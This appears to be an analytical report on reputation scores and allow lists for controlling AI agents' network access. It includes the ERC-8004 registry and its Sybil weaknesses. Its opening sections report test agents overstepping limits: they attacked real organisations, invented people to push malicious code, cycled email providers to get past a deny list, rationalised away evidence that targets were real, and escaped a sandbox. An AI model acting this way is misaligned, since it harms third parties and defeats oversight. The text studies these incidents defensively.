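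A separate case in late July involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools for a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

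In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says the outcome in several cases depended on someone being vigilant, with no technical barrier as a backup.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's first review, probably because most of the runs in that review never had a working connection. The 21% better reflects how this model behaved with a working connection, although it comes from a single exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could only succeed by going beyond the intended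 task.

### Would a score have refused the contact?

Neither organisation has published what any reputation list held about the victims, so the last two columns of this table are inferences.

| Agent under test | Service harmed or targeted | Reputation score | Allow list of only the test's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Outside organisations | Probably allows | Refuses |
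| Opus 4.7 | A company with the fictional target's name | Probably allows | Refuses, unless it goes by name alone |
| Mythos 5 | PyPI and a security company | Allows | Refuses |
| Internal research model | One company's application | Probably allows | Refuses |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | A project on GitHub | Allows | Refuses, but also blocks the tools |

Reputation scores would clearly have allowed access to PyPI and GitHub, since most coding agents need both. The companies are less certain because most are unnamed. An ordinary company probably has a clean record or almost no record, and a deny list permits both. One of them could have happened to have a bad score, since a poorly secured company is more likely to have been hacked before. The score would then have protected it, but for a reason unrelated to the agent.

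AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A reputation list might have blocked that connection, since many organisations distrust Tor. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and GitHub would have remained accessible.

PyPI had its own deny list, which it used to block sign-ups from certain email providers. Mythos 5 kept trying until it found a provider that wasn't on the list. An agent that learns from each refusal in this way may get past a list in far fewer attempts than the earlier calculation for independent attempts suggests.

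The victims could also have used a list to block the attacking machine. But Anthropic's runs had only about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and most of the scanning feeds that Li and colleagues tested took a median of one to three days to list an address. If an attack lasts as long as the run and the delay is one day, the delay formula gives coverage of at most 29% for the longest run and zero for the shortest. Somebody also has to notice the attack. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first disclosure. Neither had detected anything, although the earliest incident in that disclosure dated from April.

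### Would a narrow allow list have helped?

The exercises in Anthropic's four incidents should have needed access only to simulated machines and the model itself. An allow list limited to those would have blocked connections to every victim, regardless of its reputation.

This assumes that the list works. Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no internet access, which is stricter than any allow list, but they did have access and nobody had noticed. An allow list set up in the same environment could have failed in the same way. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it relied largely on this one layer of defence, and it now asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

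The attack by Opus 4.7 could have got past a working allowlist. If the operator had approved the fictional company's domain name and the filter had looked it up on the public internet, the filter would have allowed traffic to the real company at that domain. To prevent this, the allowlist entry would also have had to specify the target's address inside the test network.

AISI had a harder problem because its agents needed outside tools. A list that approved GitHub as a whole would have allowed the malicious contribution along with the downloads. It would also have allowed the messages that one agent left there for others on the same exercise, which later agents found and used. OpenShell can enforce rules that permit downloads but no changes, and a rule of that kind could have stopped the contribution, the messages and the upload to PyPI.

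An allow list also controls only the connections that pass through it. OpenAI's models escaped their sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and a list enforced inside that environment might not have stopped them.

### Faulty set-up and biased reasoning

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test's set-up rather than the model's conduct. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic said the models therefore took the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

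Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, while a reckless model is willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still maintains that the break-ins would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The two accounts are compatible, since the faulty set-up explains how the models could reach their victims and the faults in the models help explain why they attacked them.

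The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions during the PyPI run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model clearly said so for only about 1%. It thought the internet was simulated partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities securing its connections.

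Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. Adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Telling the model plainly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

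This is a problem for reputation services that agents consult themselves, such as Cairn. An agent could explain away a score as it does other evidence, and a good score for PyPI could encourage it. Nobody has tested this with scores, but Anthropic ran a closely related test with reminders. A message telling Mythos 5 to contact only the systems named in its task stopped it immediately in 90% of replays, but in only 40% when the model had taken three further turns since the message. An egress control, by contrast, applies the same rule to every connection, whatever the agent has been doing.

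Of the other two models that Anthropic studied in depth, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model decided to stop, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most replays.

### What the tests can't settle

The test conditions were extreme, because the models had instructions to hack something and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It checked its released safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Those results come from the company that makes the safeguards, but it makes sense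 that the safeguards would work better here than a reputation score for the destination, because they examine what the agent is doing.

Newer models also did better in a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world.

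Milder problems have occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and that agents under test worked around restrictions on websites. Some cases involved sites run by US federal, state and local agencies, which would presumably have high reputation scores. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

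### Taking the models offline

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by restricting or removing internet access, which doesn't require them to judge any destination's reputation. In August, Anthropic asked outside testers to run hacking evaluations in environments that by default can contact only the model's API, in effect an allow list with one entry. Testers can still request internet access for evaluations that need it.

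In October Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Access will stay off until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

OpenAI announced a similar change for training later that month, after what Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) calls a series of incidents. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. By November, its frontier training was running without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

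Going offline makes tests less realistic, and deployed agents that depend on the live web can't do it. AISI is trying to keep some realism by building finer network controls into its hacking exercises, as it had already done in all its other evaluations. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

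## A public reputation registry for AI agents

Agents that need the live web will keep encountering services that nobody has approved or blocked. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is meant to help agents judge these services through a public record of what other users thought of them. (A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can rewrite it.) According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025. It went live on 29 January 2026 and soon had enough use to show how an open reputation system for agents works in practice.

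### What the registries record

The standard defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number, up to two tags that name what the number measures (such as "uptime"), and sometimes a link to a longer report.
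- The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, for example by someone who has repeated the agent's work.

The validation registry could provide the strongest evidence, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working version of it on the main networks by 13 May 2026. Agents therefore had only the feedback to help them judge an unfamiliar agent.

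The reputation registry doesn't store an overall score, so each reader has to calculate one. The simplest is the mean of all n feedback values for agent a:

S(a) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

If three clients give an agent 100, 90 and 50, its score is 80.

The rules about who may leave feedback became looser over time. The first draft, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis's *ERC-8004* (2025), required the rated agent to authorise each client in advance. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept that rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but warned that false identities could still inflate a fake agent's reputation. In the version that went live, any account can rate any agent except its own, and the score can be almost any size. An agent can therefore no longer block critics from rating it, but accounts that have never used it can damage its score.

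An agent's number is also a token that its owner can sell. The registry clears the agent's payment address after a sale, but the feedback stays attached to the number, so the buyer takes over the seller's reputation. Expired domains are dangerous because of the same residual trust, but a change of owner is easier to detect here because the ledger records every transfer publicly.

### Mostly empty registrations

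Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Registrations with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
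| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of adding one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

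The paper's summary calls the declared services "live", but its method only checks that the registration file lists a service. Nobody contacted the services to see whether they responded, so the share of working agents could be lower than 3% to 15%. It could also be slightly higher, because a file counted as valid only if one field matched the standard exactly. Including services from files that failed this test raises the shares to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

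An owner may reserve a number before the agent is ready, so an empty registration isn't necessarily a sign of fraud. Some platforms also register agents for their customers. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 numbers on Base and passed on 6,909 of them. But a single description of a trading agent accounts for 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, so the totals greatly exaggerate how many different services a client could choose from. *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities on blockchain markets by October 2026, which may overstate the number of different services in the same way.

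Few agents have enough feedback for any scoring rule to work well. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate count of about 34,000 agents, found that 95% had no client feedback, which matches Xiong and colleagues' data for Ethereum. Only 35 had feedback from more than four clients.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a score must meet before an agent can safely rely on it, and the plain mean meets none of them.

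The numbers combined into a reputation score must all measure the same thing on the same scale. In the registry, reviewers use the same field for ratings out of 100, ratings out of 5, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue. On Base, 764 records have values above 100, and 730 of those report revenue. Using only records with the same tag doesn't solve the problem. On Ethereum, values tagged "review" have a median of 4 but an upper quartile of 86, apparently because some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100.

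An agent's scores also differ between blockchains. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.05. Commercial threat feeds could differ because they listed different addresses, but these scores describe the same agents.

A few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the score wherever they like. With a plain mean, one is enough. To change the mean of n records from m to a target τ, a reviewer submits the value

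v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9. A single record of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero. The registry accepts values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so no realistic number of honest ratings would protect an agent from such a record.

Limiting values to 100 makes this harder, but most agents have so few ratings that it hardly matters. The number of perfect ratings needed to raise the mean to τ is then

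k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 would need two more perfect ratings to reach 90. On each of the three blockchains, the median agent needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

A median resists extreme values much better than a mean. Suppose five honest clients rate an agent 60, 62, 65, 68 and 70, so the mean and median are both 65. If an attacker adds a rating of 1,000, the mean jumps to about 221, but the median rises only to 66.5. An attacker can still use false reviewers to move the median to any value, but needs about as many records as the honest clients have written. Even for the agent with 1,552 records, that many would cost only about $4 at Base's median price.

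Each record must also reflect a real interaction. Almost none included a proof of payment or a link to a task, but this evidence is optional, so its absence doesn't show that the interactions never happened. Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked for payments of the kind used by x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had made such a payment during the study. The others could have used a free service, paid in some other way, or only tested whether an agent was online, but a reader can't tell their feedback from fabricated reviews.

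Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than the manipulator can gain. Base agents that had received at least one clearly attributable payment had a median income of $0.70, 259 times the $0.0027 cost of a feedback record. This comparison is rough because someone who changes an agent's score doesn't receive its past income. Xiong and colleagues do not establish whether manipulated scores have caused anyone to lose money. But one extra sale worth a few cents would cover the cost of a feedback record.

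### Flagging reviewers by their funding

A new blockchain account needs a little currency to pay transaction fees, and the ledger shows which account sent it first. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding to its source and flagged as coordinated any reviewers who shared a source. When they recalculated every score without the flagged reviewers' feedback, 86.8% of rated agents on Base had no feedback left.

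Checking for shared funding could flag honest reviewers too. Many people fund a new account by withdrawing currency from an exchange, a company that trades it. An exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. The study excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funding sources but doesn't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that gives its customers starting currency would also make them look coordinated. Tracing money back through several accounts and across three blockchains makes accidental links more likely.

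The paper's payment data suggest that some flags may be wrong. On Base, 713 of the 770 records that claimed a proof of payment (92.6%) came from flagged reviewers. The rate was the same for records without any evidence, so Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof does not indicate whether feedback is genuine.

But of the 669 claimed payments traced on the blockchain in an appendix, 668 went through one marketplace's escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the work is done. At least 611 of the flagged records must therefore refer to real payments. Some of these reviewers could be genuine customers who share a source of funds, while others could be working for an operator who hires its own agents to make them look popular. The payment records alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

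Some groups of reviewers are hard to explain innocently. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts that each gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. On Ethereum, somebody seems to have been promoting the agents that clients were most likely to hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 26% of all rated agents there, but 81% of those with a valid file and a declared service. When those agents also had other feedback, the flagged reviews had raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points.

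The largest group on BNB Smart Chain could be an automated rating service whose operator meant no harm. A single account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. About 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Across the whole blockchain, flagged feedback lowered the affected scores by a median of 9.1 points where other feedback existed, which would be strange for a self-promotion campaign.

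The percentages are therefore better estimates of shared funding than of fraud. The test may also miss some fraud, because it wouldn't flag coordinated reviewers with separate sources of funds. But the case against the raw scores doesn't depend on the flags. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so its 29,444 records would represent at most 76 independent opinions even if every reviewer were honest.

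### The designers' answer

ERC-8004's designers never presented the raw mean as a trust signal. The drafts leave complex scoring to outside services, and according to Ethereum, the protocol's contribution is "to make signals public and use the same schema". The live registry's summary function calculates a mean only after the caller names the reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge all this. They shared their findings with the designers before publication and revised the paper in response.

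This is a fair defence of the registry as a public record, but it leaves most of the trust problem unsolved. An agent that knows nothing about a service usually knows nothing about its reviewers either, so it has the same difficulty deciding which reviewers to count. The designers expected reputation systems for reviewers to develop, but these had not appeared by the time of the study.

QuickNode (2026) runs a website for browsing the registry, and the site gives less weight to feedback from accounts with little history. This should reduce the influence of accounts created for a single campaign, but it also discounts feedback from honest newcomers, and an attacker can prepare accounts well in advance.

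Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard, including fixed scales for each tag, a median or trimmed mean, and a cap on each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also suggest grouping reviewers by their source of funds and limiting each group's total influence. This would help against the 80 accounts on Base, but a filter that didn't recognise exchanges could treat all of an exchange's customers as one person. Coordinated reviewers would also have reason to hide their common funding once a filter checked for it.

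### Why false identities are hard to stop

Researchers studied these problems long before AI agents existed. According to RNWY, a website that publishes trust scores for agents, John Douceur of Microsoft showed in 2002 that a system without a trusted central authority can never rule out Sybil attacks.

Douceur considered systems that test identities by making each one prove it has a resource such as computing power. An attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants. If the system doesn't test everyone at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities. Transaction fees are a weak test of this kind, since 10,000 feedback records would cost $27 at Base's median price.

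In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick studied how people can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. If a new name costs nothing, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so a bad score can't hurt anyone much unless newcomers also start with little trust. They showed that a community can sustain cooperation by making newcomers "pay their dues", for example by accepting worse treatment until they have built a record. This is inefficient, because most newcomers may be honest, but no other arrangement does much better while names are free. A community could instead charge for names or give each person one that they can't replace.

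A deny list based on the registry would therefore do little to control an agent's egress, because a service with a terrible score could register again as an unknown one.

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no useful symmetric scoring rule can resist false identities. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats every participant alike. An attacker could use false identities to copy the entire network of ratings. The copy of the best-rated participant would have the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric rule would have to give it the same score.

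The mean and the median are symmetric in this sense, and so is the formula that Cairn, the rating service described earlier, uses to combine ratings. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, Cairn's scores stayed accurate while most raters were honest, but false accusations became almost universal once malicious raters approached half of the total. If three quarters of the flags on Base are right, at most about a third of its reviewers are honest.

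Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric rules can resist false identities. These rules measure reputation from one participant's position, starting with the contacts that participant trusts and following chains of trust outwards. An attacker's false identities gain nothing by vouching for each other unless someone in the trusted part of the network vouches for them first. The most developed proposals for agents follow this approach, so each depends on how well somebody chooses the initial trusted contacts.

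### Weighting payments by who pays

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose TraceRank, which treats each payment to a service as an endorsement. Its strength depends on the payer's own reputation. The reputation r of service i is

rᵢ = sᵢ + α Σⱼ wⱼᵢ rⱼ

Here sᵢ is a starting score from outside evidence, such as an account's trading record, and α is between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼᵢ is payer j's share of the payments that service i received. Recent payments count for more, and the formula uses the logarithm of each amount so that a few large payments don't dominate.

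In Shi and Joo's example, a spam service receives $1 from each of 10,000 new accounts, while a background-check service receives $5,000 in total from 50 experienced traders. Counting either payments or dollars would rank the spam service first. TraceRank gives the spam service a score of zero because its payers all have a reputation of zero.

This example is the only evidence in the paper, which leaves testing to future work. The formula also has weaknesses that the example doesn't show. Each service's payment shares add up to 1, so the part of its score that comes from payers is an average of their reputations. Payments from new accounts can lower that average but not raise it. If the background-check service's 50 payments were $100 each, 333 equally recent payments of $1 from new accounts would halve this part of its score. This would cost a rival $333, which is a much better deterrent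 than $0.0027 but probably not enough to protect a valuable business.

The average also doesn't depend on how many reputable payers a service has. One payment from one respected account could earn the same score as 50 payments from 50 equally respected accounts, so an attacker might need to buy or steal only one such account. And a payment shows only that a client expected good service, since clients whom the service cheated have also paid.

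### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve* gives up on finding one correct score and limits how much a wrong judgment can cost. Each agent sets a limit, in money, on how far it trusts particular other agents. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of these limits connect the buyer to the seller with enough unused capacity. The payment reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback:

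- Good feedback releases the reserved capacity and raises the buyer's direct limit for the seller by the amount of the payment.
- Neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, releases the capacity without raising any limit.
- Bad feedback permanently removes the reserved capacity.

Suppose honest agents have only two links to an attacker's identities, each with a limit of $10. Every payment from an honest buyer to the attacker must use one of those links, so the total at risk is at most $20. The attacker could create a thousand more identities with huge limits for one another, and the maximum would still be $20.

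However, the bound rises with honest trade. A seller that properly completes $1,000 of orders for one buyer gains $1,000 more in trust and could later cheat that buyer of about the same amount. This still improves on an ordinary score, because the seller has to do useful work first.

To gain its first customers' trust, a new seller can buy an initial limit from a designated trusted agent, called a trust root, for a non-refundable fee of the same amount. A seller that cheats immediately can therefore take no more than it paid to enter. The fee resembles the dues Friedman and Resnick described for newcomers, but it also caps the damage a cheater can do.

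A malicious buyer could still use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. The protocol limits this damage by capping the number of links in each chain. With a cap of H links, the trust destroyed is at most H − 1 times what the attacker has paid honest sellers. If the cap is four, for example, an attacker who has paid honest sellers $100 could destroy up to $300 of trust.

In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, losses stayed within the bound even with 10,000 false identities. Because the bound follows mathematically from the rules, this result is mainly evidence that the software works. The guarantee depends more on whether the trust roots are honest, which the design assumes.

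It cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to approve a common payment. The median paid agent on Base had received only $0.70 in total, so the protocol could be too expensive for the small payments that agents often make. It also protects only the payment. A buyer that sends confidential data to a dishonest seller, or follows instructions hidden in the seller's reply, can lose far more than the price of the order.

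### Credentials for particular tasks

An agent's high score for simple work may be weak evidence that it can do harder work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build an excellent record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with a collection of signed credentials, each for a specific skill. A client that needed a legal document translated would look for an agent with a credential in legal translation from an issuer the client trusted. After each job, the client could also sign a receipt recording what the agent did, when, and to what specification.

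A credential of this kind provides more information than a website's certificate, which proves only who controls a domain name. But false identities can sign favorable credentials for one another, so a credential is only as reliable as its issuer. Tomašev and colleagues give a reputable AI consortium as an example of an issuer. Relying on such a consortium would bring back the trusted gatekeepers that ERC-8004 was designed to avoid, and the difficulty of removing one that fails.

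The paper also suggests that agents put down a deposit before starting a task and lose it if a panel upholds a client's complaint. This would make cheating expensive even for an agent that planned to abandon its name afterwards. It would also give dishonest clients a reason to make false complaints, so a client would have to put down a matching deposit to start a dispute. The paper presents a framework and reports no experiments testing these ideas.

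*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) provides some evidence for giving each agent a separate reputation for each subject. When one agent hires another for medical work, for example, the resulting trust counts mainly towards the second agent's medical reputation. In a simulation of 50 agents in eight fields, several kinds of attack, including false identities, reduced the accuracy of the top five search results by at most 4 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the simulation is much smaller than the live registry, where a single group of 20 reviewers wrote more than 21,000 records.

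## What the cases share and where they differ

In each case somebody attached a judgement to an identifier, and attackers looked for a cheap way to escape it.

| Case | Identifier scored | Cost of replacing it | Typical listing delay | Who curates | Who bears the errors | Observed adaptation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam blocklists | Sending IP address | Almost nothing with a botnet | About two weeks (2007) | Blocklist operators | Honest senders on shared servers | Many machines sending little each; borrowed mail accounts | Sender authentication; content filters behind the list |
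| Fast flux | Relay's IP address | Almost nothing with a botnet | Longer than an address stays in use | Blocklist operators, protective DNS services | Sites that rotate addresses legitimately | New addresses every few minutes | Score or suspend the domain name |
| Phishing lists and domain scores | Domain name | About $1 to $6 | Nine hours | Browser makers, security companies, independent maintainers | New sites and sites with bad neighbours | Bulk buying; cloaking | Score names at registration |
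| Reputable domains in hostile hands | Established domain name | About $7 for an expired name; nothing for a platform account | Months, if ever | The same list operators | Original owners; honest users of the platform | Taking over or borrowing good names | Reset scores after a sale; score pages and accounts |
| Certificate authorities | Certificate issuer | High, since the attacker needs a trusted issuer's keys or systems | Weeks to 18 months | Browser makers | The issuer's customers and their visitors | Forged certificates | Public logs; dated cutoffs |
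| Agent products' allow lists | Host name | A new name doesn't help | None for unlisted services | Customers and agent makers | Users whose agents can't finish their work | Leaks through approved services (in tests) | Rules on requests and their content |
| ERC-8004 registry | Agent's number | A transaction fee | Undefined; four in five agents have no feedback | Nobody; any account can rate | Honest agents with few ratings | Coordinated reviews | Medians; caps per reviewer; limits on money at risk |

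The delays are only roughly comparable. The spam delay starts at an address's first recorded spam, the phishing delay at the first victim, and the certificate delays at the first false certificate or weak key. The 2026 test incidents have no row because the harmful conduct came from the agents, and no service was trying to evade a score.

The price of a new identifier seems to matter a great deal. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the registrars and domain endings that phishers chose when registering about 28,000 domains. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious domains. Strict registration rules, such as limiting an ending to one region or profession, were associated with 63% fewer. Registrars that let programs open accounts or register names had about five times as many malicious domains as those that didn't.

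These are associations, and cheap registrars may attract phishers for other reasons too. Higher prices may also just move the abuse elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that spammers switched to other domain endings after China's .cn registry tightened its rules and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10.

How quickly registrars took domains down made little difference, probably because even a short-lived page can collect valuable passwords. The sample excluded domains that stayed up for more than a month, which could hide part of the effect. Still, the finding is discouraging for defences that rely on reacting quickly. Takedowns would matter even less to an attacker who needs only one visit from one agent.

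### Four ways around a list

The attackers' adaptations fall into four groups.

| Adaptation | Where it appears | Against a deny list | Against an allow list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the identifier | Spam, fast flux, phishing domains | Works until the new identifier is listed | Fails |
| Acquire a good identifier | Expired domains, hijacked subdomains, compromised sites | Works | Works if the list includes that name |
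| Act through a trusted party | Mail providers, GitHub, file-sharing sites, tests of agents | Works | Works if the list includes that party |
| Corrupt the scoring | DigiNotar, fake GitHub stars, the ERC-8004 registry | Works | Works if scores or outside approvals decide what is on the list |

None of the cases shows attackers evading a reputation list that governed real agents' connections, so any claim about how far each case applies to the services that agents contact is an inference.

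Attackers should be able to evade reputation scores for agents by replacing their identifiers, almost exactly as they do in the other cases, because a hostile service for agents needs a domain name and an address like any other. The best response has been to score a pattern that stays the same when the identifier changes. When CISA announced the 2025 fast-flux advisory, its official Matt Hartman called for defenders to "find and block the behavior of fast flux itself". A list for agents could similarly score batches of similar domains, but a domain bought for a single attack may fit no pattern.

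Acquiring an identifier that already has a good reputation should also work well against AI agents, as the ForcedLeak flaw showed. An allow list leaves attackers fewer names to acquire, so they may have to wait for one to become available.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests a partial solution. It argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, service address, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour, not just a name or wallet address. A change in any of these could then prompt a new assessment. This would help when somebody sells a well-rated agent, but an intruder who takes over the existing server might not need to change anything on the list.

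The tactic of acting through a trusted party probably carries over best to AI agents. They need the same large platforms as everyone else, and in tests they have already leaked secrets through approved services.

How far the examples of score manipulation apply to agents depends on who supplies the evidence behind the scores. The ERC-8004 registry already rates agents, so its coordinated reviews are a direct example. Threat feeds are harder to flood because they don't count votes, but cloaking can still give them false evidence. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of sabotage, in which a client gives a competitor's agent valid work and then falsely reports that it failed. A deny list that relied on such reports would block an honest service.

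A short allow list written by hand therefore removes the easiest adaptation and gives attackers no scores to corrupt, while a deny list is vulnerable to all four.

### How far the analogy holds

Agents are harder to protect than mail users in several ways. The hypothetical agent with 10,000 contacts a day would make about 3,750 of them during the nine hours that a phishing site typically goes unlisted. Agents also retry, as Mythos 5 did at PyPI. Agents with credentials can do damage before anyone corrects a mistake.

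Other differences favour the agent. A person won't wait while a browser searches several lists, looks up a domain's age and fetches a page twice to check for cloaking, but an agent can. But two extra seconds on each of 10,000 contacts a day would add more than five hours if the agent made them one at a time, so an operator might run all the checks only on the first visit to a domain.

More checks also mean more false alarms, unless the operator combines them carefully. If any one of five independent checks can block a connection, and each wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones, together they wrongly block about 4.9%. Weighing the results together, as the University of Pennsylvania's spam classifier did, should block fewer legitimate connections than letting each check block on its own.

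An operator also has more control over an agent's network than an internet provider has over its customers'. *SAC127*, an advisory report on DNS blocking that an ICANN committee published in May 2025, says that blocking works only if people use the DNS service that does the blocking. About 21% of internet users use public DNS services instead, according to a slide presentation of the report (Aaron, 2026). A company can send all of its agent's traffic through one egress control and block any other connection, provided the agent can't break out of its environment.

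The most important difference may be that many agents need only a few services. A mail server has to accept messages from strangers to be useful, so spam filters could never refuse every unknown sender, but an invoice agent can refuse every unknown service. The spam and phishing record therefore understates how well reputation scores can constrain agents with narrow tasks. It probably overstates how well they can constrain research agents that hold credentials, since those agents need the open web and can do more damage than a person with a browser.

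### Who governs the lists

An egress control that uses an outside list also imports its operator's mistakes. *SAC127* offers guidelines for anyone who blocks domains, whether a government, a company or a network operator. The committee takes no position on whether particular blocks are justified. According to Aaron, it recommends that whoever does the blocking should:

- determine whether blocking will achieve the goal
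- have a clear policy with a defined process for decisions and reviews
- use a technique that minimises harm to legitimate services
- leave alone networks and users outside its control

A company that filters only its own agent easily meets the last guideline. Much of the opposition to DNS blocking is to governments and courts imposing it on others. i2Coalition's *DNS at Risk* (2025), for example, argues that internet infrastructure should stay neutral about content because it was not designed to evaluate content. That objection is weak when a company is restricting its own software. It would be stronger if most agents came with the same few lists switched on, because those lists would then determine what a large part of the web's traffic could reach.

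#### Transparency

*SAC127* warns that people who don't know about a block can mistake it for an outage and try unsafe fixes. Agents could make the same mistake, and coding agents in tests often kept trying blocked connections. *SAC127* recommends that DNS servers return a standard error code when they block a name. An agent that received this code could stop and tell its user instead of trying again. But an agent still trying to connect could use the same information to look for a way around the block.

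Plonka and colleagues note that the report does not discuss where blocklists get the names they list or what evidence supports an entry. They want lists to give a reason for each entry and to use a common set of categories, so that users can compare lists. They also expect automated and AI-driven listing to make it harder to tell what a list blocks, why and when.

Publishing everything also has drawbacks, because attackers read lists. Aaron says it may be impractical to disclose a blocking policy or a full list of blocked domains. A list's operator could at least tell the owner of a blocked service what the evidence was.

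#### Appeal

A service can't get a mistake corrected if it has nowhere to complain. Prompt removal is good practice for mail blocklists, but it is voluntary and some operators have ignored it. Domain suspensions raise the same issue. According to CircleID's *DNS Censorship Report Warns of Rising Domain Suspensions*, a report by the human-rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that governments increasingly press domain companies to suspend whole websites, often with little transparency or legal oversight.

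ARTICLE 19 wants standard procedures for disputes and is taking part in ICANN's first policy process on DNS abuse, which began in March 2026. The group's proposals concern registries and registrars, so even if ICANN adopts them, they probably won't let a service appeal its listing on a private blocklist.

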